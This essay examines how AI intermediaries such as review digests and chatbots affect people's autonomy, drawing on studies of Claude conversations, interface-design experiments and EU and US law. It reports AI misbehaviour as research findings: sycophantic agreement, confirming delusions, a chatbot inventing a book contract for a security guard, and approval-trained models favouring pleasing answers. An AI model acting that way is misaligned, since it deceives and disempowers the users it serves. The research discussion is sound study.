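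But the shopper misses the complaint about the shutter in all three cases, so the shop's intention makes very little difference to what the shopper has lost, though it matters a lot to how much we should blame the shop.

### A test that looks at the person

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. Borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's phrase, they describe an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life, who treats their own reasons as the ones that count. Such a person is still open to outside influence, as everyone is.

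The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She points out that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that much manipulation is harmless or even welcome, as in courtship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that false beliefs may leave a person's values and reasoning intact but make it harder to achieve what the person has chosen to pursue. For example, a photographer who wants a reliable camera and is misled into buying one that jams has still made a choice, but doesn't get the reliable camera they wanted.

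In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of thinking into a three-part test. People are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give this person the inaccurate belief that the land is degraded scrub, when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might know and care about the species but be pressured during the conversation, without noticing, into accepting that economic needs should come first. The value judgement is then not really theirs. Or the person might understand the facts and hold to their own values,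 but be too busy to write to the council. They ask the assistant to draft a public comment, and the draft does not express their position. The same failures could happen in reverse to someone who favours the development.

The test's requirement of accurate beliefs is very broad. Someone who trusts a mistaken weather forecast has an inaccurate belief, but few people would say the forecast had reduced that person's autonomy. The requirement of authentic values is hard to apply from outside, because a conversation in which someone gives in to subtle pressure about the forest could look very similar to one in which someone hears a good argument about jobs and changes their mind.

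The test can also give a different result from the accounts of manipulation. In one of Susser and colleagues' examples, a person plans to spend the evening drinking but admits that they shouldn't. Their friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them, without revealing why, and the person decides not to drink. The friends have manipulated them, but if the articles are accurate and the new decision fits the person's values better than the old plan, the case passes the three-part test. The rosy by-product of training can fail the test even though nobody manipulated the shopper, because the shopper has a false belief.

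### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues applied their test to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models rated the conversations and summarised the patterns so the researchers did not have to read people's chats.

A transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did next, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The researchers compare this to seeing a doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health, which creates potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does.

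About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential for a person to borrow value judgements, or to act out of line with their own values, was rarer still. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use.

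Claude seldom invented facts in these conversations. Much more often, it agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed, or confidently answered questions nobody could answer, such as what an ex-partner was thinking. Users usually asked for this. They wanted a verdict on whether a partner was manipulative, or a message they could send word for word. In the camera digest, by contrast, the shopper never asked for a slant.

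The study also found some signs of actual harm. In about 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 0.018% the user had done something that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people may never notice the problem or come back to mention it.

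These results cover one company's product, and other assistants behave differently and have different users. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier could meet that standard and still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. The study is good evidence that such conversations happen and that they cluster in personal matters, but weaker evidence of how often they happen.

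The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The rise also appeared within the high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. Anthropic released new models around then, but the increase was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have left feedback about simple failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those with feedback. The researchers could not determine which of these happened.

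### Why approval is a risky thing to train on

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to take away their autonomy than to conversations in general. This held even where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was lower than usual only where there were signs, often including regret, that a value judgement or an action had gone wrong.

Developers commonly use people's ratings of answers to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. They then train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. Suppose a user describes a quarrel and asks whether their partner is manipulative. One answer says yes, and another asks what the user wants from the relationship. If users tend to approve of the "yes" immediately, the preference model will learn to score it higher, and the assistant will learn to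 give that answer. The rating won't reflect whether the user later ends the relationship and regrets it.

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) described the general problem before chatbots were common. If software is rewarded for certain user actions, it can increase its reward by steering users towards those actions, whether or not they are good for the users. The shop's sales tests fit this description too, since they count the purchase but not the shopper's annoyance when the shutter jams.

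Some evidence indicates that the danger is smaller in practice than users' thumbs ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then chose among the answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so it did not make the problem much worse, but it did not correct it either. The thumbs ratings are also incomplete, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

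### Choices that were narrowed in advance

A person could pass the three-part test and still have lost something, if a system had already narrowed the futures they considered. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* examines this possibility using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting," which refers to large and often irreversible decisions that people face knowing they are giving up another life. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting, in which outside pressure pushes a person into new values, and with drifting, in which a person ends up somewhere through inertia. According to the paper, an AI system can make drifting look like opting by ranking some paths as realistic and letting others fade from view. This can happen even when people have plenty of options.

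One of its cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where in his town to meet the agent. When no agent came, the guard printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

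The three-part test covers the guard, who believed in a contract that did not exist, but the paper's other case is harder. A student chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while it is also reducing the number of simple programming jobs for graduates. Nobody lied to the student, but according to the paper, a probability or a ranking can make such a future look more settled than it is, and people cannot learn from a prediction what they will come to value after living it.

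This is a gap in tests that check beliefs, values and actions one decision at a time. But parents, schools and careers advisers also shape which futures seem realistic to people, and many of them know less than an AI system does. The paper has no measurements, so it is unclear whether AI narrows people's ambitions or widens them. A student with no graduates in the family may hear about more careers from a chatbot than from anyone at home. Still, the paper gives a good reason to look at disadvantaged people first, because they have fewer trusted guides and would find it harder to recover from a bad choice.

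### Knowing without judging

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe another loss that can occur without false beliefs. In what they call "Epistemia", plausible wording replaces evaluation, so people feel they know something without having judged it. They trace this to the move from ranked lists to composed answers, which makes evaluation optional.

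Part of the argument is that language models have no beliefs and only follow statistical patterns in text, so a true answer would be a coincidence. That view is contentious, and the argument about readers does not need it, because someone who accepts every answer from an excellent system is also not judging those answers. It matters more how much people judged what they read before AI, since those who believed the first page they opened were not judging it either.

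Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about what happens when sources disagree. An answer composed from those sources can hide the contradiction that would have made even a lazy reader stop and think. The reader may then hold a true belief but be unable to defend it or notice when it goes out of date.

### Selection, deference and lost skills

Every summary has to select, but an operator can still be criticised for selecting for a bad reason. A surgeon who gives the odds of an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and patients may be more willing to go ahead if they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway carriage, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview is still not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a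 digest of 300 characters must leave out nearly everything, but that does not justify leaving out whatever would reduce sales. This argument gives no grounds for criticising an operator that selects with the shopper's needs in mind.

People also often defer to experts, usually sensibly. Klenk points out that we accept much of what others tell us without conscious reasoning, and that this is not manipulation. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not count deference as disempowering in itself. Patients have grounds to trust a doctor, who has long training and a professional duty to act in their interest. A shopper knows much less about the digest, which may be accurate but earns the shop money when it persuades people to buy.

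An intermediary can also greatly expand what a person is able to do, as it does for blind people who no longer need a relative to read every label. An account of autonomy should include this benefit, but it does not cancel the other effects. A person who can now read labels without a relative's help may still form a false belief about what is in one bottle.

Losing a skill need not reduce autonomy either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. In their view, the loss matters only if people needed the skill to see the world accurately, to recognise what they value or to act on it. By that standard, a shopper who forgets how to skim 300 reviews has lost little, but a person who can no longer tell whether a source supports a claim has lost much more, because they would need that skill to notice that the system had started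 to mislead them.

### Dependence or sensible delegation?

Neither heavy use nor distress during an outage is enough to tell dependence from delegation. A blind person may be very upset by an outage and still be entirely in charge of their life. Sharma and colleagues found more worrying signs in the most severe cases, where people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, or dismissed every other source of help. But some of these people were in a crisis, and relying on Claude for a few bad weeks is different from being unable to stop.

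One useful test is who set the goal. A shopper who asks for a camera under $600 that works in the cold has set the goal and delegated the search, while a person who asks whether they love their partner, and accepts the answer, has handed over the judgement. The test has exceptions, because people often find out what they want by talking it over, and an assistant can help by asking good questions.

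Another sign is whether people would stand by a decision after learning how the system had influenced it. In the book experiment, slightly fewer people in the persuasion groups kept their book once they knew which ones were sponsored, but most of those who had wanted their book still did. A shopper who learned about the shutter and the sales tests might well return the camera. Regret is a less reliable guide when the problem is a false belief, because most of the users who had adopted one went on believing it.

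The most informative sign is probably whether people's trust follows the system's performance. Someone who delegates sensibly relies on the system less after it makes mistakes and more after it proves right, as they would with an accountant, while someone who depends on it relies on it just as much either way. Researchers could test this by following the same people for months and recording what they do after the system gets something wrong. Sharma and colleagues could not do this because they looked at each conversation separately.

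## Which designs help people keep their own judgement?

People can match their trust to a system's performance only if they can tell when the system is wrong. Designers have tried to help by making answers easier to check, getting people to think before they accept an answer, changing what an answer contains, and giving the system a different job. Making answers easier to check has the most encouraging evidence, but even there most experiments measured how people rated answers rather than what they did with them.

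### Links to the exact passage

A typical citation opens a whole web page or report, leaving the reader to find the relevant part. A passage-level link opens the exact sentence behind a claim or displays it next to the summary. In the earlier example of a shop's recommendations, an easy check protected shoppers even though nobody used it. Passage-level links could protect readers of AI summaries in the same way, if those readers would start checking when the answers got worse.

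*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which an AI's explanations made people less likely to accept its wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Someone has little reason to search a 60-page report to check one figure, but might need only ten seconds to read a highlighted sentence.

Sources can help the readers who use them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which sources made people less likely to rely on a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But links can raise trust even when one of them is broken, as in Li and Aral's experiment.

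Many people don't look at a chatbot's references at all. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, and even there the rates were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but they had been asked to judge accuracy, so people without that instruction would presumably check even less.

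Citations can draw readers further into a source by opening it in stages. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that unfold inside the answer, first to an excerpt and then to evidence in the sources that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, people who used them wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as people who used a system for chatting with papers. This is stronger evidence than a trust rating because the study measured people's work. However, participants had to revise the claims, which gave them a reason to open the sources, and ordinary readers may not have one.

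### Showing how the AI calculated a figure

Many answers about a spreadsheet are figures that the system calculated. These figures do not appear in the data, so a link to a passage does not help the reader check them. The reader needs to see the calculation, but chatbots often show it as program code, which many users cannot read.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that shows how it calculated a number when the user points at it. In their example, a product manager asks where foreign customers on mobile phones give up on a purchase. The chatbot answers that 31.3% of South African users leave between adding an item to the cart and checking out. A panel shows that the system kept only mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the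 second figure from the first. The manager can then see that 31.3% is a share of all these visits. Of the visits in which someone added an item, about 47% (31.3 ÷ 67.3) ended before the checkout, which may be the figure the manager wanted.

The researchers had 90 people rate ten statements about shopping data from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four statements were wrong. In one, the AI had turned "1,844 times" into "over 2,000 times". In another, a figure given for customers aged 45 to 70 covered customers of all ages.

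| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements and program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statements and visible steps, with errors marked | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw no explanation rated the wrong statements as more accurate than the correct ones. Showing the steps apparently fixed this, but the system had already found the four errors and marked them in red, so participants may have just believed the marking. The panel was also open from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have looked for it. A real checking system would miss some errors and mark some correct figures as wrong, and the experiment did not test how people respond to that.

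In a separate experiment, all ten statements were correct and nothing was marked. Visible steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55, and code raised it to 2.44. Showing the work therefore makes people trust a figure more, which is good when the figure is right, but it remains unclear how much the steps alone would help people reject a wrong one.

### Notes on what the summary left out

Links and visible calculations don't reveal an omission such as the jammed shutter. PaperTrail, the system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built for scientists, splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. It then marks unsupported claims in the answer and shows claims from the papers that the answer leaves out.

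Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written text about papers they did not know well. They used PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with citations for about 20 minutes each. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they left about as much of the AI's text unchanged as they did with the ordinary interface. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

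The result is discouraging, but the test was not entirely fair to the design. The system responded slowly, and participants had only 20 minutes to learn a new interface and edit a text about several papers. The researchers measured reliance by how many words people changed, so a participant who fixed a serious error by changing one word would have seemed to rely on the AI almost completely.

A note on omissions has to be selective, because a full list of what a summary of several hundred reviews leaves out would be nearly as long as the reviews. A shop could list only rare but serious complaints, including the one about the shutter, with the number of buyers who made each one. Someone would still have to decide which complaints are serious, and a competitor could add a false complaint to the list by posting a single review.

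### Asking people to think first

Some designs, known as cognitive forcing, slow the person down without changing the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. One asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's recommendation, one made people wait for the recommendation, and one showed it only on request. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and often found them frustrating or cumbersome.

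When people answer before seeing the AI's answer, it cannot anchor theirs, and any disagreement is obvious. However, answering first does not supply knowledge they lack. The physicians who used CORA answered first and still missed most of its errors.

Results with language models have been less promising than the 2021 experiment. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which withholding the direct answer made people less likely to rely on wrong advice. However, it often took more time and did not reliably help people rely on the AI when they should. Both kinds of reliance matter because people can follow less bad advice just by rejecting more advice overall. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a design leads someone to reject half of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones. That person avoids 10 wrong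 answers but also rejects 20 right ones.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested questions that people had to answer before deciding whether to use an AI's work. Their 214 participants reviewed five sets of plans and drafts by GPT-4o, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan. Another had to say what would happen if a step changed. A third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

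According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants who got these questions did accept fewer faulty drafts than those who got "what if" questions, but they did not do clearly better than those who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were about half as high with the assumption questions as with none. The unadjusted averages show the opposite, so the experiment gives no firm reason to prefer these questions to no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although people who got them accepted the most faulty drafts, so their opinion would have been a poor guide for a designer.

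Forcing designs may also be least effective for the people who most need them. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more from forcing.

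*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests milder kinds of friction, such as a disclaimer or an extra click at an important decision. These would annoy people less, but someone who has to make the same extra click twenty times a day will probably stop thinking about its purpose.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

An AI system can state how likely its answer is to be right, but the statement is reliable only if it is calibrated, meaning that claims rated 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite research that found language models are often overconfident. They also cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Even when scores are well calibrated,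 people cannot tell from them which of the answers rated 70% are wrong.

Warnings about uncertainty may be more useful when they mark particular words. Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention a lab study in which highlighting based on the model's confidence helped people catch errors. A general "I may be wrong" doesn't show readers what to check, and it can also weaken correct answers, as hedging did in an experiment by Wu and colleagues.

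When sources disagree, an AI system could show several summaries. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) recommends that chatbots offer several perspectives on subjective questions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes interfaces that present several AI personas at once, a design it describes as under-evaluated.

But several AI answers may not represent several opinions. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues cite a study that asked models of different sizes and from different companies for a metaphor for time. All of them gave one of the same two answers. For the camera, it would probably be better to summarise the one-star and five-star reviews separately than to ask two personas about the same selection of reviews, because the differences between the summaries would then come from the buyers' experiences.

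### Does displayed reasoning help?

Many language models write intermediate text before their final answer, and some products show users this "reasoning" or a summary of it. Users might spot a mistake by reading it, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, and it can look like careful thought even when the answer is wrong.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argued that displayed reasoning can encourage people to defer to AI. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" invite readers to see the system as something that thinks, and therefore as something that could make a judgement for them. Whether people let it do so depends on whether they also believe the system knows more than they do. In a medical study the researchers cite, some participants who saw an AI explanation that contradicted known facts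 said that "the model must know something I don't". The researchers want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers, and AI training courses to warn people about relying on such reasons.

The paper reports no new experiment and states that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Palod and colleagues tested a closely related question by showing high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants were in five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

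| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, full reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The table doesn't support this, since people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The claim fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

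Showing arguments for and against an answer did best at helping people reject wrong answers. This design is promising because it gives readers a reason to doubt as well as to believe. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

Readers were poor judges of whether the reasoning helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time. They judged the answer correctly in 56% of those cases, compared with 67% of the cases where they rated the reasoning as unhelpful. A muddled explanation may have made them suspect that something was wrong. Commercial products usually show tidy summaries, which could remove that warning sign.

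### Giving the system a different job

Designers could give people and AI separate roles in a task, rather than have people correct the AI's attempt at it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) favours this arrangement because people lose skills they seldom use and find it hard to stay attentive when errors are rare. In a 2023 study it cites, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft than when the consultants did the writing themselves.

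The main positive example is a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, examined the images independently. Women went on to further testing if either found signs of cancer. This found more cancers and saved a lot of work. If the radiologist and the AI each miss 20 of 100 cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 4 will get past both. But their false alarms also add up, and in practice they are likely to miss some of the same difficult cases.

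Police reports could follow this model. The officer would write the report from memory, and the AI would then compare it with the recording and point out differences. That way, the AI's wording could not alter the officer's memory before the officer had written it down. This would save less time than an automatic first draft, and saving time is presumably why departments buy the software.

Where people do have to review an AI's output, Buijsman and colleagues recommend signals that a particular output may be unreliable. One kind would warn that a case differs from the system's training data. Another would show evidence the system had not considered. Their example is NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient might be addicted to opioids. It can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so doctors would benefit from a note that the prescription came from a vet.

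A signal like this could reduce the work of checking. In Google's AI Overviews, about 11 of every 100 claims lacked proper support. Suppose a detector flags 9 of those 11, along with 9 of the 89 supported claims. A reader could then find most of the unsupported claims by checking 18 claims instead of 100. But the reader might trust the two that the detector missed more because they had no flag.

The third recommendation is reflective practice. People could regularly do a task without the AI, as pilots have to in their training, and the software could sometimes interrupt them with a question about whether a choice still fits their values. This might help someone notice that months of using a writing assistant had changed their opinions. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence for either the warning signals or the interruptions.

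### Interfaces other than chat

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue that conversation is part of the problem. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, and the format makes it seem like a knowledgeable partner whom it would be odd to contradict. They propose sliders, structured queries, editable rules and simulations, with language optional, so that users could change an input and see how the output changes.

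For example, a camera's review page could have a slider that sets how many buyers must mention a fault before the summary includes it. With the slider set to five, the camera looks excellent. Lowering it to one adds a report of a jammed shutter, along with many complaints about late deliveries and perhaps a false review. The shopper would learn that the summary depends on a rule, which a conversation with an AI might never reveal.

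This proposal is untested. One drawback is that a slider helps only if people know what it controls, whereas anyone can ask a question. The researchers accept that conversation has real benefits for some people with disabilities and for language learners. A blind user would probably find a chart with six sliders much worse than a chatbot. Some products already combine the two approaches, such as Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user has chosen and cites them in the text.

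### Assistants that work for the user

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google proposed standards for AI sources of knowledge. They say such a system should demonstrate its competence, allow others to prove it wrong, and behave as a conscientious source would. They also call for technical records of where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. These standards would make an AI intermediary easier to evaluate, but they may not settle whose interests it serves. For example, a camera shop's digest could be accurate and easy to check but include only information that helps sell cameras.

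A shopper could have an assistant that works for them read a shop's reviews. An assistant paid only by the shopper would have no financial incentive to recommend bad products, unlike one that earns money from each sale. *AI Watchdog* applies a similar idea to conversations, using AI agents to look for manipulative patterns in another system's messages and help the user defend against them.

A loyal assistant can still make mistakes, and it may make the same ones as the shop's system if both run on the same model. It also needs access to the data, and cannot find the shutter if the shop gives it only the digest. The shopper would also have to trust the assistant's operator, who might later start to accept commissions. Shoppers may be able to get some of this loyalty without a new product. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request from the user was enough to overcome sponsored recommendations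 in many of the models it tested.

### Tracing harm to part of an interface

An operator or auditor choosing between these designs needs to know which part of the current one causes harm. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) developed a method for this in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*. They first reviewed 27 articles about harmful interfaces, recording what each feature looked like, how it influenced users' actions, and what resulted. A feature can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and may do so differently for experts and beginners.

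The harmful patterns fell into four groups: well-known manipulative tricks, human-like features, misleading explanations, and designs so smooth that people act on impulse. One article described how ChatGPT users who did not want their chats used for training had to give up their chat history or find a request form hidden in a help page. None of the participants in that study found the form. Ibrahim and colleagues count a feature as harmful if it has harmful results, whatever its designers intended, so their method is suitable for slants that nobody chose.

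The second part is a model called DECAI, for Design-Enhanced Control of AI. It borrows from control theory, which engineers use to study systems that respond to feedback. The interface turns a person's actions into data for the AI, and turns the AI's output into something the person sees. Because the data can change later outputs, a small design choice can have growing effects. Researchers can use the model to form hypotheses about those effects and then test them.

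An auditor of the camera digest might start with the short paragraph above the reviews, which has no link to the complaints. The paragraph makes shoppers more likely to stop reading, especially on a phone. When they buy the camera, the shop's software counts the sale as a success and writes more digests of the same kind. To test this explanation, the shop could add a link to the complaints for a random half of its shoppers and compare sales, returns and the digests the software writes afterwards.

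### Why operators may prefer the easier design

Many of these designs require effort from users, and they compete with products whose main attraction is saving effort. People rated PaperTrail as less usable than ordinary citations and disliked the most effective forms of cognitive forcing. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were satisfied with the answers they received and seldom opened the references. An operator that judges designs by user satisfaction would have little reason to add a check.

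Exposing a system's errors can also make people rate it as less reliable. When Law and colleagues included wrong statements, people who saw the errors marked in red gave the chatbot an average of 0.77 for reliability, on the scale from −3 to +3. People who saw the same statements with only the code, and missed more of the errors, gave it 1.80. A company that marks its AI's mistakes could therefore look worse than a rival whose AI makes just as many but doesn't mark them.

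Operators have more reason to offer designs that save effort, such as links to the exact passage, because they can sell them as a convenience. Customers who pay for mistakes, such as hospitals and newspapers, also have a reason to buy a slower system if it prevents expensive errors. A shop that earns money from each camera it sells has much less reason to tell people about a problem with the shutter, unless returns cost it more than the sales bring in.

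## What does the law require?

The law may give a shop a reason to mention a jammed shutter when it has no commercial reason to do so. As of December 2026, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and China have no general statute on AI systems that stand between people and data. Operators have to follow broader rules on manipulation, advertising, search engines and automated decisions. Some of these rules ban a practice outright, while others apply only if someone can show that the practice changed people's decisions or harmed them, which is often hard to do for a slanted summary.

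### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, which European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes as non-binding. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The conditions are cumulative, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, so an authority has to establish all of them:

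- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment would probably meet the first three conditions, because it played down the other books and led many more people to choose a sponsored one. But the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so it would be hard to argue that anyone suffered significant harm. The Act's preamble refers to important effects on health or finances, and states that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. An assistant that steered people's savings into a scam would be a much clearer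 case.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, at least when a system exploits psychological weaknesses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The Act supports this broader reading, because Article 5 covers effects as well as aims, and the preamble states that the harm need not be intended. Still, the word "purposefully" must limit the ban in some way. An overly positive tone that merely results from training is hard to call purposeful, while software that tests twenty summaries on shoppers and keeps the one that sells most comes closer.

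In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the manipulation ban, but it added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, effective from 2 December 2026.

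### Human oversight and labels

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much ("automation bias" in the Act's wording), and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

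These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and some police work.

Most intermediaries will remain outside Article 14 even then, because review digests, search summaries and meeting notes are not on the list. Software that drafts police reports may also be missing from it, since the closest entry covers systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. Article 14 also sets no test of whether reviewers catch errors. A regulator could interpret the word "effectively" as requiring evidence that they do. A provider might hope that a warning in the manual is enough, but general warnings did little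 in the experiments on human review.

California regulates police reports more directly. Under SB 524, a 2025 law, police must disclose when they used AI to draft a report, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it. The agency must also keep the first draft and a record of the footage used to produce it. Keeping the draft is probably the most useful requirement, because it lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed.

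Article 50 of the AI Act covers disclosure and has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add these marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

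Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, which could encourage reviews in name only. Even with this disclosure, readers don't know what an AI-written summary left out or who paid for it.

### Consumer law in Europe

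The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much easier to use against slanted shopping advice. A trader can break it by presenting true statements in a way that is deceptive overall, or by leaving out information the average consumer needs. An authority has to show that the practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase, but not that anyone suffered significant harm.

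Advertising can be unfair even if the trader misleads people by accident. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian travel agency's advertising could be unfair even though the agency had taken reasonable care. The agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, which had promised exclusivity and then broken the promise. A shop whose AI model leaves complaints out of a review digest therefore can't defend itself by saying it meant well. It has a better defence if the full reviews appear right below the digest, because the Directive takes account of limited space and of information the trader provides elsewhere.

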